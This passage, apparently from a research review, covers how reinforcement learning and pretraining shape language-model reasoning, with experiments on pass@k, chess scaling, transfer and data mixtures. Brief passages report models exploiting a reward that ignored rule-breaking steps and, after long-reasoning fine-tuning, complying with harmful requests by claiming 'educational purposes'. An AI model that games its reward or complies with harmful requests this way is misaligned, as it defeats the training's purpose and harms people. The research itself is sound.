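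A solution could contain at most 256 tokens. The model could solve the easiest problems within this limit by applying one rule at a time, but the harder ones required shortcuts that combined rules in a single step. For example, if ae shrinks to c and bc shrinks to a, a model can go straight from bae to a. The training text contained no such shortcuts.

With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 62.5% of the easiest problems, 18.75% and 6.25% of those at the next two levels, and none at the hardest two. After RL, the model could solve problems at the hardest levels within 16 attempts. Each level had only 16 problems, so the percentages are rough.

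According to the training records, the model got better at applying single rules in the first few thousand rounds of RL. Valid shortcuts became more common from about round 5,000, and by about round 12,500 they outnumbered single-rule steps. By the end, most of the shortcuts the model used were ones it had used earlier in training.

The reward depended only on the format and the final symbol, so the model could also succeed with steps that broke the rules. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with a simpler method that keeps only the successful attempts and trains on them as ordinary text. The simpler method worked better at first but then levelled off, and it produced many more invalid steps than GRPO.

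GRPO also learns from failures, which probably explains the difference. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, and an invalid step appears in one of the two successes and in five of the six failures. The simpler method would train the model to repeat that step, whereas GRPO would make the step less likely because it is more common among the failures.

RL produced shortcuts reliably only if the pretraining text had often contained several shrinking steps in a row. The same number of shrinking steps scattered through the text wasn't enough. The network apparently had to learn short procedures before RL could compress them.

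The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3 4B on logic circuits, again with a limit on length. On four levels of problems too long to solve step by step, the RL-trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems within 16 attempts. Before RL, the model rarely solved any, even with 1,024 attempts. The researchers also tested the RL-trained model on 9 circuits for a simplification it had never needed in training, and it used the simplification correctly on 7 of them.

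These experiments are good evidence for the recombination account, because the complete solutions were extremely rare before RL but the individual steps were common. They don't show that the problems had been entirely beyond the starting model, which might have solved some of them one step at a time if it had been given more room to write.

### What pass@k leaves open

Both sides of the dispute rely heavily on pass@k, which has weaknesses in both directions. When a base model eventually gets the right answer, it may be a lucky guess, unless the task rules that out or researchers check the reasoning, as Yue and colleagues did. If the reasoning is sound, the base model could already solve the problem before RL.

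We learn less from a base model's failure, because a model makes far more attempts during RL than in any test. With 256 problems per step and eight attempts at each, a run includes about two million attempts in 1,000 steps. A solution that appears once in 100,000 attempts would almost never appear in a test with 1,024 attempts (k = 1,024), but it would appear about 20 times during training.

Comparing the two curves at large k doesn't show whether RL added new solutions either. A lower curve after RL means that the model has lost access to some solutions, but it may have gained others in the same run. An overall percentage also can't show whether the two models solve problems in the same way.

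For these reasons, *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* defines a model's reach as what it can produce within a stated budget of sampling and training. Some solutions are common, some are rare but appear with enough attempts, and some require a series of unlikely steps. Others are so improbable that no realistic amount of reweighting the model's outputs would bring them within reach. The paper predicts that RL will create new abilities mainly when something extends the model's search, such as tools or interaction with an environment.

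Qu goes further and argues that we should ask what RL can do for a particular model on a particular task, given the solutions and component skills the model already has, because the general question of whether RL creates abilities has no answer.

Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moved the first digit to the end, and the other added 3 to the first digit. Models first learned both operations separately, and some also trained on a few hundred examples that combined them. They then went through identical RL on combined problems. The table gives the percentage solved in one attempt:

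| Training before RL | Qwen3 1.7B, before RL | Qwen3 1.7B, after RL | Gemma 3 1B, before RL | Gemma 3 1B, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate operations only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.6 |
| Plus 100 combined examples | 6.4 | 45.2 | 54.8 | 97.9 |
| Plus 300 combined examples | 75.1 | 98.8 | 96.0 | 98.9 |

In the first row, Qwen3 and Gemma could both do each operation almost perfectly before RL, but neither solved any of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts. Only Gemma improved with RL. Qu examined Gemma's earlier attempts at the training problems and found that it had solved 6 of 2,000 at least once, which was apparently enough for RL to work. A similar difference could explain why *Select and Improve* and Yuan and colleagues disagree about whether a model needs practice at combining skills before RL.

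Testing the component skills was less informative. Some models saw the addition only inside combined examples and never learned to do it separately. With 300 such examples, RL still raised their success on combined problems to between 17% and 40%. Qu acknowledges that the experiments haven't shown that measuring component skills improves on predictions made from the rate of complete solutions alone.

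### A scaling law for chess

If the starting model matters this much, the results of RL should be predictable from pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with chess, because small models can play it and a program can check every move.

The researchers pretrained networks of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to predict the moves in human games from the website Lichess, using a vocabulary of 81 tokens. Supervised fine-tuning then taught the models to write out several possible continuations of a game before choosing a move. In the RL stage, a model earned a reward only if it played every move of a puzzle's solution correctly. The researchers removed any game from the pretraining data that contained a position from the puzzles.

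They ran RL on 36 pretrained models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, and fitted this law to the results:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

R is the share of moderately hard puzzles that a model solves in one attempt after RL, and C is the amount of computing used for RL. C₀ is a fixed reference amount, 10²⁰ arithmetic operations.

The term f(L) is the expected success rate at that reference amount. It depends only on L, the model's pretraining loss on unseen human games. The fitted curve is roughly f(L) = 0.03 + 130 · e^(−12.85·L), so lowering the loss from 0.55 to 0.50 raises the expected success rate from about 14% to 24%.

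g(N, T) is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. It rises with the number of pretraining tokens T and, more weakly, with the number of parameters N. Using ten times as many pretraining tokens adds about 1.7 percentage points to this gain. If g is 5 points, a model that would solve 24% of the puzzles with the reference amount of RL compute should solve about 19% with a tenth of that amount.

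Pretraining loss strongly predicted success after RL. The rank correlation between them, which compares only the order of the models, had an absolute value of 0.93 for small amounts of RL and 0.99 for the largest amount. The correlation between the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens and the rate of gain was 0.84.

When the researchers left out each run in turn and predicted its result from the others, the typical error was about 2 percentage points, or 1 point if they used the model's measured loss instead of an estimate. The error rose to nearly 5 points when they predicted all the 680-million-parameter runs using only the smaller models, so the law is less reliable for models larger than those used to fit it.

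The straight-line trend also can't hold indefinitely, because it would eventually predict success rates above 100%. Only the 20-million-parameter models were trained long enough to show where they would level off. Their estimated ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% on a broader set of puzzles, and models with lower pretraining loss had higher ceilings. This supports the idea that pretraining affects the success rate a model can eventually reach through RL, as well as how quickly it improves.

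#### Dividing a budget

Developers with a fixed amount of compute have to divide it between pretraining and RL. When the amount was small, using nearly all of it for pretraining gave the best results, because RL did little for a weak model. As the amount grew, the best share for RL increased, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model.

Under the fitted law, the best share of compute was about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model and 28% for a 680-million-parameter one. These percentages are approximate because results changed little near the best split. For pass@16, more pretraining was often a better use of compute, since RL barely raised pass@16 in the larger models.

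#### What happened to individual moves

Shen and colleagues also estimated the probability a model gave each legal move before and after RL. If RL only strengthened existing preferences, raising all the old probabilities to the same power and rescaling them would reproduce the new ones. For a 50-million-parameter model, the best such formula accounted for only about 17% of the change.

On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three choices. On harder puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong top choice while the correct move stayed outside the top three.

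On one very hard puzzle, the pretrained model put about 95% probability on a wrong move and almost none on the right one. Fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves, and RL gradually made the right move the most likely, though a different wrong move kept a substantial probability.

This helps explain why earlier studies reached opposite conclusions. RL uncovered rare solutions and reinforced mistakes in the same run, so pass@1 could rise a lot while pass@16 hardly changed. The models' written analysis also improved, mostly because they considered more and better moves. They didn't look further ahead, and they rarely found a complete four-move solution.

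#### The mathematics check

To see whether the pattern extends to language, the researchers pretrained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on mathematical and general text. They saved 14 versions at points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens, then gave each the same fine-tuning and RL on mathematics problems. Again, versions with lower pretraining loss did better after RL, and versions with more pretraining improved faster.

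All 14 versions came from one run of one model, and loss fell as the number of tokens rose, so the experiment can't separate the effect of lower loss from the effect of more tokens. It also can't test how model size matters. The chess results are a limited guide to language models because chess has exact rules and a tiny vocabulary, the puzzles have a single correct solution, and the models don't need knowledge of the world. The general relationship may carry over, but there is no reason to expect the same percentages.

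### Pretraining loss and a coding agent

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar test for a commercial coding agent. Cursor, which makes a code editor, built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters. The company first continued next-token training on mostly code, then used RL on realistic programming tasks with the same tools the finished agent would have.

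To find out whether the extra pretraining helped, Cursor ran a smaller experiment on a Qwen3 coding model with 30 billion parameters. It gave three copies different amounts of extra pretraining, followed by the same fine-tuning and RL. Copies with lower loss after fine-tuning reached higher reward after the same number of RL steps.

This is valuable because the tasks involved tools and many steps, unlike those in nearly all the other RL experiments. But three copies of one model can show only a rough trend. Loss may have been a better guide here than a test score. In a 2025 study by Kang and colleagues, which Qu cites, models with higher scores after fine-tuning sometimes ended up worse than lower-scoring ones after identical RL. Pass rates over many attempts and loss on unseen examples predicted the final results better.

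During Composer 2's RL, both its average score and its best score over several attempts rose. Cursor takes this as a sign that RL did more than make the model produce solutions it could already find more often. That conclusion depends on how many attempts the best score covers. If RL only raised the success rate on a task from 1% to 20%, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts would still rise from 8% to 83%. To rule out this explanation, Cursor would have to show that the starting model couldn't reach the same solutions with far more attempts.

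## Studies of transfer from trained tasks to untrained ones

Most of the reinforcement learning (RL) experiments tested models on the kind of problem they had trained on. Users ask for far more kinds of tasks than developers can train for, so it matters how far the gains extend to other tasks. This is also evidence about where an ability came from, since elicited abilities should improve across many tasks and newly taught ones mostly on tasks similar to the training tasks.

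### Changing the rules

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with RL on two tasks whose rules could be changed. In a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards into an equation that equals 24. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model followed a route through city streets. It was trained with compass directions such as "north" and tested with relative ones such as "slightly left". The prompt always stated the current rules.

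Both methods started from the same fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, a model that also processes images. In other tests, the model trained on pictures of black cards and then saw red ones, or trained on routes in New York and then had to navigate other cities. All figures are percentages:

| Test | Starting model | After further SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, new values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
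| Navigation steps, new directions | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Card game, new colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation, new cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

RL improved every score and SFT lowered every one, though RL's gain on the card game with new values was small. Some of that gain also depended on feedback from a program that checked the model's answer during RL and let it try again. The score rose by 6 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.5 with one.

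RL also needed some SFT first. When Chu and colleagues applied RL directly to the base model, every run failed because the model's rambling output gave the checker nothing to reward. After too much SFT, however, RL couldn't restore performance on new rules.

The fine-tuned model's score of 1.3% on navigation is probably worse than random guessing, which suggests it was still answering with compass directions. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested this kind of explanation with the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. After SFT with moves that were always named "up", "down", "left" and "right", Qwen2.5 7B solved 98% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles but none when the prompt gave the moves new names.

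The researchers then kept the new names in the prompt but scored the answers by the old ones, and the model solved 93% of the puzzles. It could still solve them, but it ignored the new names. That part of the prompt had never changed in training, so the model did not need to use it. When each training example used random words for the four moves, the model solved 84% to 92% of puzzles with new names.

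Varied prompts didn't help with harder puzzles. On a larger grid with two boxes, the model solved only 9%, compared with 40% when the training examples also included written reasoning and 10% after RL. But the reasoning came from another model already trained with RL on the same task. The RL comparison was also weak, since a Llama model trained with RL solved only 43% of the ordinary puzzles. The experiment shows that better data can fix SFT's failure on new rules, but it doesn't show that RL is unnecessary.

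### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models trained to reason. Those trained with RL generally kept or improved their abilities outside mathematics, while those trained with SFT often got worse at tasks such as following instructions. These models differed in many other ways, so the researchers also trained two copies of Qwen3 14B's base model on the same mathematics problems. They trained one with SFT on solutions written by a larger Qwen model, and the other with RL using only the final answers.

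The average score in mathematics rose from 27.7 to 49.8 with SFT and to 53.8 with RL. On four tests that need little reasoning, the average fell from 45.7 to 21.1 with SFT but rose to 53.2 with RL.

The researchers summarised transfer with an index:

transfer index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tasks) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

This index can mislead when a starting score is low. Another SFT model, trained on solutions without long reasoning, had an index of 741 on other reasoning tasks, compared with 80 for the RL model. Yet its four scores on those tasks average 44.1, compared with 51.0 for the RL model (the paper reports these averages as 45.2 and 60.0). The index was so high mainly because one planning score rose from 10.7 to 69.3, while the model improved little in mathematics.

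#### Why RL may forget less

One explanation is that RL changes a model less than SFT does. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that RL preserved earlier abilities better than SFT even when both did about equally well on the new task. How much a model forgot depended on how far its probabilities on the new task had moved from the starting model's, measured by KL divergence. Lambert reports that this distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting.

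Suppose a base model answers a question correctly in its usual style 18% of the time, correctly in an unfamiliar style 2% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. If RL raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor until the model is always right, the model uses its usual style 90% of the time and the unfamiliar one 10% of the time. If SFT uses only examples in the unfamiliar style, the model could end up using that style every time. Both models always answer correctly, but the KL distance from the starting model is 1.6 after RL and 3.9 after SFT.

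This explains why a model might keep its old abilities. It doesn't explain why practice at mathematics would improve its code.

#### Longer fine-tuning

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, suspected that earlier studies had stopped SFT too soon. They trained the same Qwen3 14B base model on 20,480 mathematics solutions with long written reasoning. After one pass through the data, they saw the same weak transfer as the earlier studies. With further training, scores in several other subjects fell at first, then rose above the base model's.

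The table compares the two studies' results in per cent. LiveCodeBench tests programming, GPQA tests graduate-level science, IFEval tests instruction-following, and HaluEval tests whether a model can recognise made-up claims.

| Test | 2025 study: base | 2025 study: SFT | 2025 study: RL | 2026 study: base | 2026 study: SFT, eight passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 | 37.5 | 55.1 |
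| GPQA | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 | 44.1 | 63.3 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 | 64.2 | 68.9 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 | 54.7 | 72.8 |

The base model's scores differ between the studies, so the test set-ups must have differed too. But even compared with each study's own base scores, SFT had opposite effects in the two studies on three of the four tests. The 2.3% score on HaluEval is also suspicious, because the test asks yes-or-no questions and guessing would get about half of them right. The fine-tuned model had probably stopped giving answers in a form the scoring program could read.

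Training repeatedly on a small set of examples worked better than training once on a larger set. With the same number and size of training updates, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave a GPQA score of 59.9%, compared with 46.8% for one pass through 20,000.

Ren and colleagues also trained the model on long solutions to the number game Countdown. This raised its GPQA score from 44.1% to 53.0% and its AIME score from 14.7% to 41.7%. The game contains no science, so the model had probably picked up general habits such as checking its work and abandoning bad approaches. With the same data, a weaker base model, InternLM2.5 20B, improved on AIME only from 1.7% to 2.3%, which fits the elicitation account.

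Unwanted behaviour also carried over to untrained tasks. After training on mathematics with long reasoning, models complied with more harmful requests, sometimes after reasoning that the answer was for "educational purposes". The effect was much smaller when the training solutions left out the reasoning.

#### Equal numbers of attempts

Comparisons of SFT and RL often give RL more material to learn from. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), RL used eight attempts at each mathematics problem, while SFT initially used one correct solution. RL raised Qwen2.5 7B's average on 12 other reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT with one solution per problem transferred less well.

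When SFT used as many correct solutions as RL had found, about 39,000, it performed nearly as well as RL. Adding about 98,000 incorrect attempts eliminated the remaining difference, perhaps because many of them contained useful steps. SFT outperformed RL when a tenth of its data came from a stronger model and the rest from the RL-trained one.

Most of the best training data therefore came from a model that had already been through RL. SFT could pass on what that model had first learned through RL. The result suggests that the difference in transfer came largely from the data rather than the training method.

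Answer format may also have affected these averages. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the RL-trained model scored 45.7%. A model fine-tuned only on the stronger model's solutions scored 1.1%, well below the roughly 10% expected from guessing.

### Which subjects benefit from RL on others

RL transfers better to some subjects than to others. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) built Guru, a set of 92,000 automatically scored problems in six areas: mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation (predicting what a program will do) and questions about tables. They trained Qwen2.5 base models on 3,000 problems from one area at a time and tested them on all six.

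Models improved at mathematics, code and science after RL in other areas, but improved little at logic, simulation and tables unless trained on them directly. The researchers suggest that pretraining had covered the first group much better, so almost any RL could elicit those abilities. They didn't measure how much of each subject the pretraining data contained, and difficulty may also have mattered. Even within mathematics and code, training in other areas raised scores much more on easy tests than on hard ones.

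Logic puzzles show how narrow the gains can be. In a zebra puzzle, the solver uses clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house. The 7-billion-parameter Guru model, which was trained on such puzzles, scored 39.4%. Three models that other groups had trained with RL from the same base, mostly on mathematics and science, scored 1% or less. The test gives partial credit, so these low scores may partly reflect answers in the wrong format.

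The puzzles also bear on whether RL adds abilities. On AIME problems, the smaller base model caught up with its RL-trained version at 64 attempts, much as Yue and colleagues found. On zebra puzzles, RL raised the success rate even with many attempts. One would expect this difference if the base model already knew a lot of mathematics but had rarely seen such puzzles.

Harder training problems don't always produce broader gains. When Cheng and colleagues kept mainly difficult mathematics problems, the AIME score after RL was 21.7%, compared with 15.8% without this filtering, but the score on HumanEval, which contains simple programming problems, was 73.1% instead of 82.3%. Mixing all six areas worked better. A model trained on 3,000 problems from each generally did as well in each area as a model trained on that area alone, and sometimes did better.

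### From one agent task to another

Agents need to transfer skills between tools and environments as well as between subjects. In an early test of this, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (*AgentTuning*, 2023) fine-tuned chat versions of Llama 2 on 1,866 trajectories, mostly written by GPT-4, from six kinds of task, including online shopping, database queries and household chores in a text-based game. They mixed these with ordinary chat conversations, then tested the models on six other agent tasks.

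The average score on those new tasks rose by 76% for the 7-billion-parameter model and by 176% for the 70-billion-parameter one. The next table shows how much each kind of training data contributed. The scores are scaled so that the average of the models in the study is 1.

| Model | Before training | Chat data only | Agent data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
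| 13B | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| 70B | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 1.40 |

For the two smaller models, nearly all of the gain came from ordinary chat data, and training only on agent data made them much worse at new tasks. Agent data added a clear benefit only for the largest model. The researchers chose the proportion of agent data by checking which mixture did best on these same tasks, so the tasks weren't a completely independent test.

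More than a third of the gain by the largest model (70B) came from a set of simple computer tasks, on which its success rate rose from 0.7% to 60.7%. The 13B model had solved 19.6% of them before any agent training, so the 70B model had probably failed for some basic reason, such as writing commands in the wrong form. Zeng and colleagues found that fine-tuning had greatly reduced invalid actions and repetition on some of the training tasks. They concluded that Llama 2 already had some agentic ability and that the training had activated it.

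#### NexForge

Developers now generate far more agent data. *NexForge* (Zhao, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts from a written description of an ability, such as office work. AI models research which tasks the ability involves, then create the files and software each task needs. A strong model attempts the tasks, and the developers use its trajectories for supervised fine-tuning.

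The NexForge team created 2,000 office tasks in this way, such as analysing spreadsheets and drafting recommendations. Training on them raised the Elo rating of the base version of Qwen3.5 35B from 813 to 1338 on GDPval, a benchmark of realistic professional work. Elo ratings come from comparing pairs of models on the same tasks. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 525 points means that the trained model should win about 95% of comparisons with its base version. The team ran the comparisons itself, using another language model as the judge.

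Separately, training on 3,600 command-line tasks raised the same base model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 22.5% to 52.0%. Zhao and colleagues report no GDPval rating for that model, which would have indicated whether the command-line training also improved office work. They use "domain transfer" to mean applying the same data-generating system to a new subject. Each model was trained on data made for the kind of work it was tested on, so the results don't show that skills carried over from one kind of work to the other.

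The results also don't show transfer between scaffolds, because the team used the same scaffold to collect the command-line trajectories and run the tests. A stronger experiment would train one copy of the model on command-line tasks and another on office tasks, then test each copy on both kinds of task in an unfamiliar scaffold.

### Checkable and open-ended work

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that there is a "growing chasm" between AI performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. Such a gap would be evidence against broad transfer, which should make models improve about as quickly at other tasks as at those that can be checked automatically.

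METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that public models could complete, with a 50% success rate, some checkable tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The models usually matched or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. METR also found that models were improving at tasks that are hard to score. Open-ended ability could therefore still be improving even if the gap between it and performance on checkable tasks grows.

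OpenAI's figures from the same month, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, show that its agents succeeded at 79% of research tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. This gap doesn't fit a simple division between checkable and open-ended work, because serving code can be run, tested and timed, while monitoring often calls for judgement.

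One possible cause of uneven results like these is training data. Public text contains a lot of ordinary code but probably much less code for serving very large models, because companies tend to keep that code private. The Guru results suggest that RL on other subjects does little to make up for such a gap.

The quality of the reward also matters. Suppose a model answers correctly 10% of the time, and a checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones. About 31% of the rewarded answers are then wrong, so training also reinforces mistakes. Cheng and colleagues had this kind of difficulty with science questions, which had free-form answers that a small language model had to judge. They kept only about 3,600 of 31,700 questions, partly because the questions and the judge were unreliable.

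Task length can also create a performance gap without any difference in skill, because small error rates compound. A model with 93% accuracy per decision would complete about 75% of four-decision tasks but only 23% of 20-decision ones.

Finally, the gap may come partly from measurement. A test suite can miss bad code, and a judge of open-ended work may reward a confident style. OpenAI's percentages also depend on which tasks its researchers chose to hand over. Comparisons of training methods can be wrong too. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites work that found that bugs in the training software accounted for some reported advantages of other methods over ordinary SFT followed by RL.

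Researchers could separate some of these causes by changing one at a time. For example, they could train two copies of a model on the same checkable problems, give one copy accurate rewards and the other deliberately noisy ones, and have people grade both on open-ended work. If the copies did equally well on the checkable problems but differed on the open-ended work, reward quality would be part of the explanation. If both did badly on the open-ended work, missing training data or poor transfer would be more likely causes.

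## Experiments that change the pretraining data

Some of the explanations so far depend on guesses about what a base model's pretraining data contained, such as Cheng and colleagues' suggestion that it covers mathematics better than logic puzzles. A more direct method is to change the pretraining data, keep the rest of the training the same, and test what the finished model can do.

Most of these experiments fix the total number of tokens, so adding one kind of text means removing another. If 20% of a training mixture is code, removing the code makes room for 25% more of everything else, and the model may get better at history simply because it is trained on more history. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of removing code and adding other text.

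### Code in the mixture

Developers include code in pretraining even for models that aren't meant to write programs, partly because many believe it improves reasoning. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, tested this by training six models with 470 million parameters from scratch, each on 200 billion tokens. The share of code in the training data ranged from 0% to 100%.

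With 25% code, the average score on reasoning tests in ordinary language was 3.4% higher than with no code, and the score on factual questions was 3.4% lower. These are relative changes, so a 3.4% gain would raise a score of 50 to 51.7. The reasoning score held up until the share of code passed 75%, but by then the factual score was 31% lower. A model trained only on code did 18% worse at reasoning and 86% worse at factual questions.

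The order of the training data also mattered. One model was trained on 200 billion tokens of code, then on 200 billion tokens of text with a little code mixed in. Another was trained on equal parts code and text for all 400 billion tokens. Both were trained on roughly as much code as text overall, but the first scored 8.8% higher on reasoning than a text-only model, and the second only 3.2% higher.

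Aryabumi and colleagues replaced 15% of the programs in a code-only model's training data with GitHub discussions, question-and-answer pages and notebooks. Reasoning performance improved by 6.3% and coding performance fell by 9.4%, which suggests that text about code was more useful for reasoning than additional programs.

Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, separated the two on a much larger scale, using a collection of 10 trillion tokens. They put standalone programs in one category and code mixed with explanations in another. They then trained models with and without the standalone programs, keeping the mixed material in both cases and replacing the removed programs with more of everything else.

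The standalone programs made the models much better at programming, but lowered their average score in mathematics by 14%. The score fell by 23% on the competition problems in MATH and by 47% on the harder OlympiadBench, but hardly changed on GSM8K's school problems. Some of this loss is probably because the models without standalone programs were trained on more mathematics in their place. The experiment is evidence against programs being an especially good source of mathematical ability, but it doesn't prove that training on them harms that ability.

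Including mathematics text in the pretraining data raised scores by 37% on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, but lowered them by 17% on CruxEval, which tests reasoning about what a program does.

In a third experiment, the researchers kept the amount of mathematics constant but replaced some of it with more visibly structured, step-by-step material. The average mathematics score rose by 18%, with large gains on hard problems, but the GSM8K score fell by 6%. The structured samples were about five times as long as those in the original mathematics collection, so length may explain some of the gain.

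Different definitions of code explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. Aryabumi and colleagues counted formats such as Markdown and HTML as code, and files in these formats contain a lot of ordinary writing. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025) found that the effect also depends on the task. More code in pretraining helped with arithmetic and with tasks whose output has a formal structure, but could hurt performance on purely linguistic and factual tasks.

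Requests to software tools have this kind of formal structure. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) notes that they consist largely of braces, quotation marks, colons and short names, which are common in code and rare in prose. Suppose a request needs 20 such tokens. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.99 will write a valid request 82% of the time, while one that gives each 0.8 will do so about 1% of the time. Training on code could therefore help a small model use tools even if it didn't improve the model's reasoning, although a valid request can still be the wrong one.

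Meaningless sequences can teach a model a useful operation. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) first trained models on strings of balanced brackets, and their accuracy at finding one item in a long context rose from 10% to 98%. To close a bracket correctly, a model has to look back for the matching opening bracket, and a similar operation may help it find a fact earlier in a document.

### Tracing answers to documents

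Retraining a large model without each document in turn would cost far too much. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, instead estimated how much each document had contributed to an answer. They studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million pretraining documents. The estimate for document x is

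influence(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x, θ)

θ is the model's parameters, f is the log-probability of the answer, and L is the loss on the document. The two gradients (∇) measure how the answer's log-probability and the document's loss respond to small changes in the parameters. H describes the curvature of the training loss, and its inverse is used to estimate how the parameters would change if the document had slightly more weight in training. A positive result means the document made the answer more likely.

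For each model, the researchers compared 40 factual questions with 40 simple mathematics questions, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. They looked for the answer to each question in its 500 most influential documents. For the smaller model, they found the answer for 55% of the factual questions but only 7% of the mathematics ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and 0%.

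The influential documents for mathematics questions often showed a method instead. For each of the 20 slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included code or mathematics showing how to calculate a slope. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers, whereas most factual questions depended on separate sets of documents. This supports the view that a model can learn a procedure from text and apply it to a problem that the text doesn't contain.

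Code was overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful documents for mathematics. Both effects could occur within a single training mixture, which may be another reason studies of code have conflicting results.

Ruis and colleagues could examine only 2.5 billion tokens of pretraining data, so they may have missed rare documents that contained the answers. They also ignored the fine-tuning data and some parts of the network. In a separate check, they removed influential documents from a fine-tuning set and retrained a model. Its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random, so the influence estimates reflect causal effects to some degree. But the mathematics in the main study was very simple, and the results may not hold for long proofs or programming tasks.

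### Facts that a model can recite but not use

When a model is fine-tuned to answer factual questions, the wording of its pretraining text can determine whether the fine-tuning works at all. In an earlier paper from the *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and wrote biographies giving each person's birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small networks from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, and tested them on questions about the other half.

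When each person had one biography with the facts in a fixed order, the model memorised the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. It answered 96.6% correctly when each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order. A larger network and more than a thousand passes through the single biographies didn't fix the problem.

Allen-Zhu and Li explain this by looking at where the model stores the facts. Suppose a biography always gives Anya's birth date, then her university, then her employer. The model can learn that a person with that birth date who went to that university works at Meta, without linking Meta to Anya's name. It then can't answer a question that gives only her name. In the fixed-order model, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal state could rarely identify the employer until just before the text named it.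 In the model trained on varied biographies, the classifier could identify the employer almost perfectly before the text had given any of the facts.

Giving varied biographies to only some people also improved answers about people who had just one. Adding questions about half of the people to the pretraining data raised accuracy for the other half to 86.6%, even when each person had a single biography. However, the questions outnumbered the biographies by about four to one, a much higher ratio than in ordinary web text.

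*How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which reuses this design, also calls varied wording crucial. The results cast doubt on any attempt to predict benchmark scores from loss when the training data differ.

Ruis and colleagues cite evidence that even reworded test questions in the pretraining data can raise scores and escape a search for matching phrases. A score raised this way overstates how well the model would do on new questions. But in the biography experiment, pretraining on questions taught the model something more general, because it got better at answering questions about people who weren't in the practice set. A developer who adds question-and-answer text to pretraining may get both effects, and the benchmark score alone can't separate them.

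### Preparing a model for reinforcement learning

*OctoThinker* used mid-training to study why some model families respond well to RL and others don't. It first compared how Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B responded to the same RL on mathematics problems. Qwen's scores rose a lot, and its correct solutions gradually got longer. Llama improved little or got worse. It tended to give a final answer immediately and then repeat itself until it reached the length limit.

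They then trained copies of the Llama model on different mathematical text, using 20 billion tokens for each, before applying the same RL. The copy trained on MegaMath-Web-Pro, a collection of web pages, gained a lot from RL, while the copy trained on FineMath-4plus, another such collection, gained only a little and fell into the same repetition. Since the token counts were equal, the difference came from the text.

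Adding worked solutions with long reasoning helped further but made RL unstable. Solutions with short reasoning helped only when the mixture also included about 1% general instruction data. Results after RL kept improving as the amount of mid-training increased, though the base model's benchmark scores before RL often changed little.

The final recipe used 220 billion tokens and brought Llama models level with Qwen2.5 models of the same size after RL. The original Llama models had no such extra training, so the comparison with them doesn't hold data or compute equal. Qwen's developers haven't published their full training data, so we can't tell from this result what they did. Still, the result shows that a model family's poor response to RL needn't be permanent.

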